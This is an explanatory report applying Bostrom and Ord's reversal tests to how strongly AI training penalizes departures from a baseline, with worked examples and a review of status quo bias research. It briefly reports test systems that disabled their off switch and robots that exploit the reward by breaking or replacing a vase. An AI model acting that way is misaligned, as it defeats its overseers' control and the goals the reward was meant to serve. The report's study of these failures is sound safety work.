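# The double reversal test and the strength of AI penalties for departing from the familiar

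## Penalties for departure from a baseline, and status quo bias

In reinforcement learning, engineers score an AI system's behaviour with a numerical reward and adjust the system to score higher. Some designs subtract a penalty from that reward when the system moves away from a familiar baseline, such as the state a room would be in if the system had done nothing, or the answers an earlier version of a language model would have given. Other designs leave the reward unchanged and cap how far the system may move from the baseline. Someone has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty or where to set the cap.

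Psychologists and economists have documented that people tend to keep an existing option because it exists. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed two checks on this tendency, the reversal test and the double reversal test. They were writing about enhancing human intelligence, not AI training, so applying their tests to a penalty coefficient already in place means combining two separate literatures.

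### A reward that leaves things out

The reward that engineers write down is a proxy objective, which only approximates the true objective, what people want from the system. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes for the measure. The proxy and the true objective can agree in all the ordinary cases but differ in unusual ones, and hard optimization tends to lead to the unusual ones.

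Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that much of the difficulty in specifying a reward lies in listing everything that should stay as it is while the system does its task. A designer can usually state the task itself fairly well, but anything left off that list has no effect on the reward. Suppose a household robot is rewarded for a clean floor, and a vase stands on the shortest route across the room. If the designer didn't mention the vase, breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the robot will break it if the shortest route is also the fastest way to clean.

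Lindner and colleagues borrow an argument from earlier work by Rohin Shah and others that penalizing change helps because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The vase is where it is because someone wants it there, so a rule against large changes to the room is a crude substitute for the long list that the designer never wrote. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a larger hope for much more powerful systems. A catastrophe is a large change, so a system that avoids large changes would also avoid catastrophes, and "change little" may be easier to build into a machine than the full range of human values.

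Shah's argument relies on the present state of things being good. If a house has a gas leak, a rule against change would prevent anyone from fixing it.

### The formula and its three parts

Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most of the proposals. In slightly shortened notation it is:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and R_spec is the reward as the designer specified it. The penalty depends on the baseline state bₜ, a measure d of how far the actual state is from that baseline, and the penalty strength λ ≥ 0.

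For the robot, the obvious baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had stayed in its dock. There are other candidates, and Naiff and Goel go through their faults. If the baseline is the room exactly as it was when the robot switched on, the robot does better by undoing other people's changes, such as putting back a chair that a resident has just moved. Using the room as it would be if the robot had never acted avoids this, but can make the robot undo its own good work. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example of a machine that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so the machine collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A third baseline is what would happen if the system stopped acting from now on. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but if the system is driving a car along a highway,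 the baseline is a crash.

The distance measure is also hard to design, because every movement rearranges an enormous number of atoms and the designer has to decide which changes matter. Naiff and Goel recount a thought experiment in which a system tallies displaced mass and finds that its work has nudged the Earth very slightly off balance, which makes the planets drift over a billion years. The death of every human being is a trivial change compared with that displacement. One proposal, relative reachability, instead measures change by which states the system can no longer reach. It therefore counts a broken vase as a bigger change than a moved chair, which can be put back.

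No choice of the penalty weight λ can make up for a bad distance measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste, so that a kilogram of harmless oxygen counts the same as a kilogram of poison. The system leaves the plant idle if λ is high, but at a lower λ it runs the plant and may release the poison.

With the baseline and the distance measure fixed, the robot's choice depends on λ. In an invented example, the fast route past the vase earns 10 and lies 4 units from the baseline, because the vase breaks. A careful route earns 8 and lies 1 unit away. Staying in the dock earns 0 and lies at the baseline. The robot compares 10 − 4λ, 8 − λ and 0. Below λ = 2/3 it takes the fast route and breaks the vase. Between 2/3 and 8 it takes the careful route. Above 8 it stays in the dock and doesn't clean the floor.

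In general, when λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the system is restrained only by a reward that the designer already suspects is incomplete. When λ is very high, the penalty for any departure from the baseline exceeds any reward the task could give, so the system does nothing new. Useful values of λ lie between these extremes.

Lindner and colleagues quote a suggestion by Alexander Turner and others that λ expresses, loosely, how wrong the designer believes the specified reward might be. This gives designers a basis for judging a choice of λ, but no method for turning a degree of doubt into a number. λ also generally has to convert the units of the distance into the units of the reward. If the robot's makers measured distance in units half as large, every distance would double and the same behaviour would need half the λ. The same value of λ may therefore set a quite different strength of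 penalty in another project.

### Caps, and distance between language models

A deviation budget replaces the per-unit penalty with a cap on distance from the baseline. The robot may do anything that stays under the cap without penalty. With a cap of 2, it takes the careful route, just as it does at λ = 1. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of distance at which the penalized problem and the capped problem have the same solution.

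But such a value of λ does not always exist. If there is a third route that earns 8.1 at a distance of 1.9, the robot takes it under the cap of 2, because no other route within the cap earns as much. No value of λ makes this route the best choice, because any penalty heavy enough to rule out the fast route makes the careful route the best choice.

A language model has no room and no vase. Its baseline is a reference policy, an earlier version of the model that engineers keep the new version close to, and the distance lies between two sets of probabilities. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new policy P and a reference policy Q it is:

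D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is a sum over all possible outputs, where each output contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, multiplied by its new probability. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose a model can answer only yes or no. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the new policy answers yes 90 percent of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37.

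Unlike an everyday distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, so swapping them in the example changes the result to 0.51. The penalty for a shift of ten percentage points also depends on the starting probability. Raising the probability of "yes" from 50 to 60 percent gives a penalty of 0.02, while raising it from 1 to 11 percent gives 0.17, about eight times as much. The penalty is therefore heaviest for making rare outputs common.

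In this setting, β usually denotes the penalty strength. Suppose yes earns a reward of 1 and no earns 0, with the same reference policy, which gives each answer half the time. At β = 10, the optimal policy answers yes 52.5 percent of the time, barely more often than the reference policy. With the reward and reference policy unchanged, the figure rises to 73 percent at β = 1 and above 99.9 percent at β = 0.1.

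### Status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate, or irrational, preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Someone who keeps an old arrangement for a good reason is therefore not biased, and Goodhart's law may give a designer a good reason to penalize departure from a baseline. But the strength of the penalty may still reflect status quo bias if it stays at its current level only because someone once set it there.

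Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how households value a reliable electricity supply, and their study is a much-cited case of status quo bias outside the laboratory. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) summarize the results in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*. The Californian customers surveyed fell into two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including its current service, and the customers understood that their answers would help to set company policy. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 percent put their own plan first, and 5.7 percent preferred the other group's plan, though it came with a 30 percent cut in rates. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 percent put their own plan first, and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable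 service at a 30 percent higher rate. It seems unlikely that both groups just happened to have the plan that suited them.

The laboratory evidence goes back to Samuelson and Zeckhauser's *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave questionnaires to 486 unpaid students. One question asked students to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing among four investments. In the neutral version, the inheritance was cash. In the others, much of it was already in one of the four investments, and students read that the taxes and commissions on any change were insignificant. Each student saw only one version. The table shows the percentage who chose each investment, by how the question presented it.

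| Investment | As the status quo | Neutral version | As an alternative to the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| High-risk company | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| Treasury bills | 29 | 18 | 17 |
| Municipal bonds | 47 | 32 | 21 |

Each investment was chosen most often when it was the status quo. But the groups were small (the 47 percent is 9 of 19 students), and the difference between the first and last columns was statistically significant only for municipal bonds. Pooling all the questions gives stronger evidence. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that if 25 percent of people would choose an option from four in a neutral setting, 38.5 percent would choose it as the status quo.

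Another of their questions is closer to the choice of a coefficient, because the answer was a quantity on a continuous scale. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. They all had the same information about demand, but were given different figures for what the previous commissioner had allocated to the town in an earlier drought. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, students gave the town 153,000 on average. When it was 200,000 they gave 183,000, and when it was 300,000 they gave 200,000. A difference of 200,000 in the earlier allocation changed the average answer by roughly 50,000, so the earlier figure influenced the students' answers but did not determine them.

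In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication of four of the questions with American participants, 311 in a first round and 316 in a second. They found good support for the bias in three questions, including the portfolios, and little or none in the fourth, about the colour of a new car. In the portfolio question, each of the four investments was again most popular when it was the status quo, but the differences were not significant for the two company shares. Xiao and colleagues also judged the original experiments too small to give precise estimates, and they advise caution about calling the bias pervasive. They did not repeat the water question, so the evidence from the experiment most like setting a coefficient still comes from the 1988 students.

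### Why the experiments do not prove irrationality

Samuelson and Zeckhauser themselves list reasons why staying put can be sensible. Switching may cost something, or the alternatives may be uncertain. Analysing the options again may take more effort than it is worth, and people who have forgotten why they made a choice can still reasonably presume that they had a reason. Kahneman and colleagues admit that the electricity customers who had frequent outages might have learned to cope with them. In another experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 percent declined to trade. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the students may have grown attached to their gifts, in which case declining reflected a preference rather than an error of judgment.

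Several of these explanations do not apply to the portfolio question, because its wording removes the financial cost of switching and participants had no prior experience of the imaginary investments. Xiao and colleagues suggest that participants may still have been put off by the effort of comparing them. They also note that the bias almost disappeared in the car colour question, where changing one's mind was easy and the result was certain. This is roughly what one would expect if sensible caution caused a fair part of the effect, although they did not test this explanation. Even a result free of these problems would show only that the status quo label changed some people's choices, not which of them chose badly or which investment was best. Bostrom and Ord concede that "it is hard to prove irrationality or bias" and rest their case on the whole body of studies.

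An engineer who leaves λ at its old value can offer most of the same defences. New training runs cost money, the old value has not yet caused a disaster, and whoever set it may have tried a dozen others first, though they may not have. Lindner and colleagues describe a common practice of starting with a high λ and lowering it until the system behaves as desired, which they consider insufficient in general for finding the right trade-off. A configuration file doesn't show whether a value was carefully tested or left over, so engineers need another way to tell whether a chosen strength is right or merely the one already in place.

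## How the reversal test and the double reversal test work

Bostrom and Ord devised their tests for a dispute about raising human intelligence. They suppose that scientists have found a medically safe and affordable way to do this, for instance by genetic engineering, and ask whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance. Nobody can work this out rigorously, because the social and political effects are too hard to predict, and people would disagree about which effects were good even if they had a complete list. People therefore have to rely partly on intuition, which a bias can distort.

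Opponents of enhancement had given several reasons for expecting it to go badly. Cleverer people might become bored more quickly or invent worse weapons. If only the rich could afford the treatment, it would widen inequality. Some writers argued that if everyone had it, nobody would gain, because intelligence helps people mainly by putting them ahead of others. Supporters thought these objections reflected a bias against the new, and opponents could accuse supporters of a bias in its favour. Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to judge between the two sets of intuitions.

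### The reversal test

Suppose someone thinks that raising intelligence would make the world worse. Bostrom and Ord ask this person whether lowering it by an equally safe method would make the world better. They expect the great majority to say no. Anyone who says no believes that the present level is better for society than a slightly higher or lower one, and it is fair to ask why.

The general form of the reversal test applies to anyone who thinks that changing a parameter in either direction would have bad overall consequences. It is then up to that person "to explain why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

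The test relies on the rarity of local optima. A local optimum is a value that is better than the values close to it on either side, like the top of a hill, which need not be the highest hill in the region. Write G(x) for how good the consequences are when the parameter has the value x. If G is a smooth curve, then for a small change δ:

G(x + δ) ≈ G(x) + G′(x) · δ

Here G′(x) is the slope of the curve at x. If the slope is positive, a small increase makes things better, and if it is negative, a small decrease does. Small changes in both directions can make things worse only where the slope is zero, and a typical curve has few such points. Bostrom and Ord conclude that, without some special reason, it is implausible that the present value happens to be at one of them.

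Opposing a large change in either direction is much less suspicious than opposing a small one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the parameter runs from 0 to 100, with three equally high, symmetrical peaks at 20, 50 and 80. A change of 1 makes things worse in both directions only if the parameter starts within half a unit of a peak, which covers 3 percent of the range. A change of 10 does so from anywhere within 5 units of a peak, or 30 percent of the range. Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that the test tends to be less conclusive about very large changes.

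Some people who oppose an increase have nothing to explain, because they would welcome a decrease. The philosopher Michael Sandel argued against genetic enhancement because he thought it was good for people to be open to what they have not chosen. He seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so Bostrom and Ord allow that his view may pass the test.

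Bostrom and Ord are less satisfied with *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council suggested that a much longer life might be worth less to the person living it, and asked whether people should then undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not favour doing so, but also denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council stopped there. They say that if it believes longer and shorter maximum lifespans would both be worse, it should give readers an argument for that view.

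### Four replies to the reversal test

Bostrom and Ord consider four possible reasons for keeping a parameter where it is. They think these reasons can succeed in some cases, but that none succeeds against a safe and affordable enhancement of intelligence.

One reply to the reversal test is that evolution may already have moved a trait to its best value. If a larger or smaller heart had suited the human body better, natural selection would probably have produced one, so anyone who thinks the average heart is the wrong size has to say why. Bostrom and Ord accept this reply under four conditions. The trait must have the same role in society now as it had in the Pleistocene, when the ancestors of modern humans evolved, and its trade-offs must not have changed. Evolution must have had enough time to find the best value, and the trait must affect people's well-being today in the way it once affected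 reproductive success.

These conditions may hold for the heart, but Bostrom and Ord argue that they do not hold for intelligence. Life on the savanna did not require reading or arithmetic. A larger brain uses more energy, which mattered when food was scarce, and a larger head made birth more dangerous before surgeons could perform caesarean sections. Some improvements may have required several mutations that never occurred together. Natural selection also favours traits that lead to more descendants, which may include a capacity for cruelty.

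Another possible reply is that the burden of making the change would outweigh its benefits. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but switching might be so expensive that it is unclear whether the United States should do it. This reply can succeed even if the present value is not a local optimum, provided that the one-off burden is greater than all the later benefits, which can accumulate for generations if the improvement is permanent. For example, schools might have to redesign their curricula for enhanced children, but Bostrom and Ord point out that schools often rewrite curricula for trivial reasons anyway. They admit that nobody can weigh every such burden against the gains. The weighing again relies on intuition, which status quo bias may also affect.

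Defenders of the argument from risk also concede that the present value is probably not the best, but they say a mistake could be so serious that nobody should try to improve on it. Suppose a change has a 90 percent chance of a gain of 1 and a 10 percent chance of a loss of 20. The expected result is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it is better to leave things alone. If the possible loss is only 5, the expected result is +0.4, and the change is worth making although the outcome is just as uncertain. Bostrom and Ord hold that uncertainty is a reason to keep the status quo only when the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

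They think the unexpected gains from greater intelligence could be enormous. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as people are today. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music, so if it had refused, it would have had little idea what it was turning down. More intelligent people might also be better at dealing with pandemics and other dangers, so refusing enhancement also carries risks.

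The remaining reply comes from person-affecting ethics, which holds that people ought to benefit those who already exist or who will exist whatever anyone decides. On this view, if enhancement would bring different people into existence, their better lives would be no reason to create them. The reply is also relevant when a change is so radical that it would turn an existing person into someone else.

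It has little force against modest enhancement of people already alive. Almost everyone agrees that lowering one's own intelligence by eating lead paint would be foolish, so anyone who denies that a slight increase would be good has to explain why the present level is best. As for radical change, children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. Bostrom and Ord add that people alive today could benefit from creating more intelligent children, who might invent more cures or take better care of them in old age.

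### The double reversal test

People judge costs and risks partly by intuition, so Bostrom and Ord propose a second test. It uses a story in which keeping intelligence at its present level takes deliberate action.

In Bostrom and Ord's example, a hazardous chemical has entered the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. The chemical will cause mild brain damage and lower the population's intelligence. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people should surely take the therapy.

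Many years later, the chemical is about to vanish from the water, and people's brains will gradually recover. Because the therapy's effect is permanent, intelligence will then rise above its original level. People could prevent this by poisoning the water themselves or by having simple brain surgery. Bostrom and Ord think either would be absurd.

The table illustrates the story with invented numbers, using 100 as the original level. The last row shows a different scenario, in which nobody poisoned the water but people took the therapy anyway.

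| Situation | Effect of poison | Effect of therapy | Level of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poison | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poison, no therapy | −5 | 0 | 95 |
| Poison and therapy | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| Therapy, after the poison has gone | 0 | +5 | 105 |
| Therapy in a world without poison | 0 | +5 | 105 |

People end up with the same level of intelligence in the last two rows. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise to 105 once the poison has gone, it is also good to raise it to 105 where there was never any poison, because the consequences are equivalent.

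In its general form, the double reversal test applies when someone thinks a parameter should neither rise nor fall. The first step is to imagine that a natural factor is about to move the parameter in one direction, and to consider whether it would be good to offset this with an intervention that keeps the parameter where it is. If so, the second step is to imagine a later time when the natural factor is about to vanish, and to consider whether it would be good to reverse the intervention. If not, there is "a strong prima facie case" for making the intervention even if the natural factor had never appeared. This conclusion is stronger than that of the simple reversal test, which only requires the defender of the present value to give a reason for it.

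The test separates two meanings of "status quo". The phrase can mean the current value of the parameter, in this case an intelligence of 100, or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The two usually coincide, so someone who opposes enhancement can appeal to both at once. They differ when the poison is about to vanish, because intelligence will rise if people do nothing and stay at 100 only if they act. Someone who would then let it rise evidently does not think 105 is too high, and needs another reason to oppose a therapy that leads to 105.

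A preference for doing nothing can itself be a bias, which complicates the test. Bostrom and Ord mention omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harmful outcome that results from inaction to a less harmful one that results from action. People might refuse to poison the water only to avoid acting, and their refusal would then be weak evidence about whether 105 is better than 100. It could help to change the story so that the poison stays in the water indefinitely unless somebody opens a valve, which takes no money or effort. Those who would open the valve cannot be relying on a preference for inaction.

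The method of reversal also affects people's answers. Most people would object to poisoning a water supply whatever they thought about the ideal level of intelligence, and brain surgery is only slightly more appealing. A fairer version of the question would involve a way of lowering intelligence as safe and cheap as the therapy that raised it. Many people would probably still refuse, but their refusal would be better evidence about the level itself.

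### Why the second test is supposed to absorb the replies

Bostrom and Ord hold that the double reversal test already takes the four replies into account. When people consider whether to lower intelligence from 105 to 100, they are supposed to weigh all the considerations. If evolution had made 100 the best level, 105 would be worse, and people would have a reason to go back. If 105 had dangers that nobody could foresee, those dangers would exist whether or not the water had once been poisoned.

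The same applies to most transition costs. Schools would have to adapt to cleverer pupils in either case. And if a rise of five points turned people into someone else, it would do so whether it came from the poison vanishing or from the therapy. Someone who has considered all this and judges that people should let intelligence rise cannot then use the same considerations against raising it directly.

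This reasoning holds only if the consequences of the two routes to 105 do not differ in any important way. Bostrom and Ord consider that people may have become used to the therapy by the time the poison vanishes, so keeping its effects might cause less distress than introducing it from scratch. They think it utterly implausible that this could be reason enough to oppose enhancement.

The other possibility is that enhancing healthy people would set a precedent for further enhancement, while treating people for poisoning would not. Bostrom and Ord reply that an opponent would have to show both that direct enhancement was significantly more likely to lead to further enhancement and that further enhancement would be bad. They also extend the story to a series of disasters, in each of which a new poison lowers intelligence, a permanent therapy makes up for the damage, and the poison later disappears.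 With the invented numbers, intelligence would be 150 after ten disasters. They ask at what point people should refuse the therapy, or keep the poison to prevent the next rise. The series builds a very large change out of small ones, so an opponent of the large change has to object to a particular step.

### Cases where the present value survives

The tests do not favour every enhancement. Bostrom and Ord consider a proposal to make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit the present range of heights, so the change would be costly, and everybody growing by the same amount brings no obvious benefit. Someone who opposes making people either taller or shorter can therefore meet the simple reversal test by pointing to transition costs.

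Average height can also survive the double reversal test. If something threatened to make people shorter, they might have reason to take growth hormone to keep their height the same. If the threat later disappeared, they might also have reason to stop taking the hormone, since otherwise they would start growing taller. Reversing the first intervention makes sense here, so the test doesn't support taking the hormone when there is no threat. The reversal is also far milder than in the water story, because people only have to stop taking a drug.

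Bostrom and Ord say this example is not meant to be realistic. Average height has been rising along with better nutrition, which is a reason to celebrate the trend, and the inconvenience of a taller population could hardly justify the medical risks of trying to stop it.

Bostrom and Ord describe a more general exception when they discuss inequality. Suppose that only the wealthy can afford to raise their intelligence, and someone objects that this would make society less equal. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be an improvement if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage instead. An objector who says no has to explain why the present intelligence of the wealthy is best for society. The question works differently for a person of average welfare, because moving that person either above or below the average creates inequality. The average is by definition a local optimum for equality.

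### What the tests do not cover

Both tests concern consequences. Bostrom and Ord do not claim to have answered objections based on duty, such as the view that altering a person's genes is wrong however well things turn out. They also allow that there may be a moral difference between raising intelligence and letting it rise, even if the consequences are the same. A person who gives great weight to that difference could approve of every step in the water story and still reject the therapy in a world without poison.

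The tests can still help with an argument that appeals to both duties and consequences. Some writers oppose genetic changes to future generations as a tyranny of the living over the unborn. When part of the worry is that more control over future people would have bad effects, Bostrom and Ord suggest asking whether less control would have better effects. Parents already have a good deal of control over their future children through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy and the way they raise them.

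### The burden of proof

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) disputes both how Bostrom and Ord characterize the reversal test and the range of cases they say it covers. He argues that they need to clarify the burden of proof and that they overlook a way of meeting it.

Bostrom and Ord's own paper supports the complaint about clarity. They first say people must show that the present value is a local optimum, but later let them meet the burden by pointing to transition costs, which doesn't require showing that. They are also inconsistent about what follows from failure. In the formal statement of the test, failure gives reason to suspect bias, but they later write that for those who cannot pass, "the indictment of status quo bias stands". The first, weaker version is easier to defend, since a person can hold a sound opinion without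 being able to explain it.

Another way to meet the burden need not damage the test itself. Bostrom and Ord present their four replies as the best they could think of for their opponents, and allow that someone might pass the test in some other way. But their verdict on intelligence depends on every reply failing, so one good reply that they missed would undermine it. They say that the test applies in principle to any continuous parameter, but that it is more useful in some cases than in others. They suspect that it changes fewer minds about economic policy, perhaps because people have more experience of thinking about changes there. Clarke holds that the test is useful over a narrower range than they recognize, so their concession only partly resolves the disagreement.

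Alfred Nordmann, whose 2007 critique Clarke cites, objects to imposing the burden at all. People who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that it was real. In Nordmann's view, Bostrom and Ord reverse this by requiring people to justify not preparing for a future that nobody can know. He compares this to creationists who demand absolute proof from biologists and, when they don't get it, treat their own doctrine as an equal alternative. He also thinks the simple test presents a false choice between believing that human traits are already optimal and endorsing enhancement.

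The best reply is that the burden falls only on people who have made a claim, not on those who say "I don't know." Someone who says that both more and less intelligence would be bad has made two predictions, and it is reasonable to ask what supports them. The choice is also wider than Nordmann suggests, since a person can oppose a change because of its cost or risk without believing that the present value is the best. His remaining complaint is that the whole question distracts people from more pressing ones. Bostrom and Ord assume a safe and affordable technology, and their argument does not show that one is coming.

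### Parameters that depend on each other

Nordmann concedes that his charge of a false choice does not apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test. But he thinks this test shows even more clearly what is wrong with the approach, which treats a human being as a collection of parameters that one can optimize separately. He would rather start from people's historical situation and ask why they should change it in one way or another.

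Bostrom and Ord can answer part of this, because they ask about the overall consequences of changing a parameter, including its effects on everything else. Their discussion of evolution links intelligence to energy use and the dangers of childbirth, so they do not assume that traits are independent.

But connections between parameters weaken the argument that local optima are rare. Suppose that each extra unit of some trait adds a benefit of 1, and each unit of mismatch between the trait and its surroundings subtracts 2. At present they match. Raising the trait alone by one unit gives 1 − 2 = −1, and lowering it by one unit gives −1 − 2 = −3. Nobody chose the present value for its merits, but it is a local optimum because people have built their surroundings to fit it. Raising the trait and adapting the surroundings to match would still gain 1 per unit. Height is somewhat like this, since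 people have made doorways and cars to suit it.

A parameter value that has stayed in place for a long time may be better than nearby values simply because other things have adjusted to it. That is a good reason not to change it alone, but it is weak evidence that the whole arrangement is the best available. Bostrom and Ord would count readjusting those other things as a transition cost and ask whether the later benefits outweighed it.

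### The cost of getting there

In a 2009 chapter that Clarke also cites, Christian Weidemann grants that the double reversal test is sometimes useful but thinks it can obscure the issue, because with many enhancements the very question people need to decide may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs.

The water story does obscure one such cost, the price of the therapy. By the time the poison vanishes, people have already paid it, so it has no bearing on whether to keep the benefits. In a world that never had the poison, they would still have to pay. Suppose the therapy costs 8, falling from 100 to 95 would do 10 units of harm, and rising from 100 to 105 would bring 5 units of benefit. When the poison arrives, the therapy is worth having because it prevents a loss of 10 for a price of 8. When the poison vanishes, people gain another 5 at no further cost and have no reason to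 reverse the therapy. They have now given both answers the test requires. But in a world without the poison, the therapy would cost 8 and bring a benefit of only 5, so taking it would be a mistake.

Bostrom and Ord have a partial defence, because they stipulate that the therapy is safe and affordable, and they claim only a prima facie case for using it. If the price is close to zero, the counterexample fails. Their test includes the difficulties of adjusting to higher intelligence, which people face in both worlds. It leaves out the expense and risk of the intervention itself, so anyone who applies the test to an expensive or dangerous change has to account for these separately.

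### Bias in the other direction

Both tests begin with a person who opposes change, so someone who welcomes every proposed increase never faces the simple reversal test, however poor their reasons. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, uses "progress bias" as a general name for whatever drives unwarranted optimism about science and technology. He argues that its causes may be as strong as status quo bias, and he proposes a separate test for reducing it. The double reversal test can partly counter this optimism, but only when somebody thinks to apply it to an enthusiast. For example, an enthusiast for greater height might agree on reflection that people should stop taking the growth hormone once the threat to their height has passed.

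Another objection is that status quo bias may be worth keeping. In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen questions Bostrom and Ord's attempt to cancel its influence, arguing that such inborn inclinations probably still have some adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord's conditions for the evolutionary reply apply here too. A taste for sugar helped people at risk of starvation but harms people who can buy a chocolate bar whenever they like. A reluctance to change may likewise have protected people in the past, but whether it still does depends on how closely the present choice resembles the ones our ancestors faced.

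## Applying the two tests to a penalty strength

Nobody appears to have applied either test to the strength of an AI penalty in published work. Alignment researchers do know the simpler test. The Alignment Forum, where many of them post their work, has an entry called *reversal test*, but its example is the human lifespan. The example below is therefore original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

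According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most projects that train language models on people's judgments in 2026 penalize the new model for its KL divergence from a reference policy. Someone on each of those projects has to choose the penalty's strength, β, or accept the code's default.

### The current coefficient and the familiar world

"Status quo" here can mean either the present value of λ or the familiar world that the penalty protects. Bias towards the present value keeps λ where it is, whether that is too high or too low. Bias towards the familiar world pushes λ up, because a designer who overrates the way things are will see more harm in every departure and want a heavier penalty.

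Suppose a team has inherited a penalty strength λ that is too low. Attachment to the existing number discourages the team from raising λ, but attachment to the familiar world encourages it to, so the two biases partly cancel. If the inherited λ is too high, both biases discourage the team from lowering it. A team's reluctance to change λ therefore doesn't show whether λ is too low or too high.

A simple penalty on change favours the familiar world by design, since it reduces the reward whether a departure is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the system running their chemical plant discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. It should do so, but a penalty on change would discourage it. Suppose instead that the plant has captured carbon dioxide for years, and a new system could stop at no cost. A penalty measured from that baseline would discourage stopping. Anyone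 who would leave things alone in both cases is favouring whichever state came first.

Designers may still have a safety reason for penalizing changes that look like improvements. The online post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* compares penalizing any change in what a system can achieve with penalizing only losses. In one test environment, systems penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while systems with the broader penalty did not. But the broader penalty can also discourage desirable changes more strongly. A designer who accepts this to keep the system from disabling its off switch may have no attachment to the familiar world.

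### Why a trade-off does not justify a particular number

Bostrom and Ord's challenge works for intelligence because people have no obvious reason to expect its benefits to peak at today's level. But engineers add penalties because they expect a system to do harm if the penalty is too weak and to be useless if it is too strong, so they already expect the best value to lie in between. A designer's claim that a far higher λ and a far lower one would both be worse is therefore not suspicious.

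A designer needs a reason to claim that the best value of λ is the one already in the configuration file. The designer might say that the robot breaks the vase if λ is too low and never cleans the floor if it is too high. That explains why the best value lies between the extremes, which nobody disputed, but it doesn't explain why that value should be 0.1.

Under the reversal test, designers who believe that both a slightly higher and a slightly lower λ would give worse results should explain why the present value is the best nearby, or why switching to a better one would not be worth the trouble. It is not enough to say that a trade-off exists.

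Engineers have their own version of the evolutionary reply, which is that somebody tried other values and this one worked best. The conditions that Bostrom and Ord set for the biological reply carry over fairly easily:

- The coefficient must have the same role as when someone tuned it, with the same baseline, distance measure and scale of reward.
- The balance of benefit and harm must not have shifted. It might shift if a more capable model finds ways to exploit the reward that an older model missed.
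- Someone must have tried enough values to come close to the best.
- They must have compared the results by what people want from the system. If they compared them by the proxy objective, they would tend to favour the weakest penalty.

An inherited setting is a value that engineers carry over from earlier code or papers without retesting it for the new use. It may fail any of these conditions.

The reply from transition costs also applies, since retraining and retesting a system can cost more than a small improvement is worth. The reply from person-affecting ethics has no obvious counterpart.

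Naiff and Goel point out that expecting a good value between the extremes assumes a smooth passage from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective", with a usable range in the middle. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes how this assumption could fail for a very powerful system. Its designers might lower the penalty coefficient λ a million times while the system does nothing, then jump over the safe range with the next step. Or there might be no safe range. If the system did anything useful, people would hear about it, and the news alone might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. The system would then have to either do nothing or have a large impact, and no value of λ would make it both safe and useful.

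### An example with a known best value

Suppose a warehouse robot rearranges aisles so that it can pack parcels faster. Let x be the number of aisles it has changed from the layout the staff know. Each changed aisle adds a to the robot's reward, and the distance measure is x²/2, so the robot chooses x to maximize:

ax − λx²/2

Changing slightly more adds reward at the rate a and penalty at the rate λx, so the robot does best to stop where the two rates are equal, at x = a/λ.

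The company's true objective is different. Faster packing is worth 0.5 per aisle, but the staff lose their way in a strange layout, and this harm grows with the square of the number of aisles. The true value is:

0.5x − 0.05x²

The table shows the results for a = 1.

| λ | Aisles changed | Benefit | Harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 3.33 | 2.22 | 1.11 |
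| 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.67 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

The best penalty strength is 0.2. At 0.1 the company gains nothing from the robot's rearranging, because staff confusion cancels out the benefit of faster packing.

### Flat peaks

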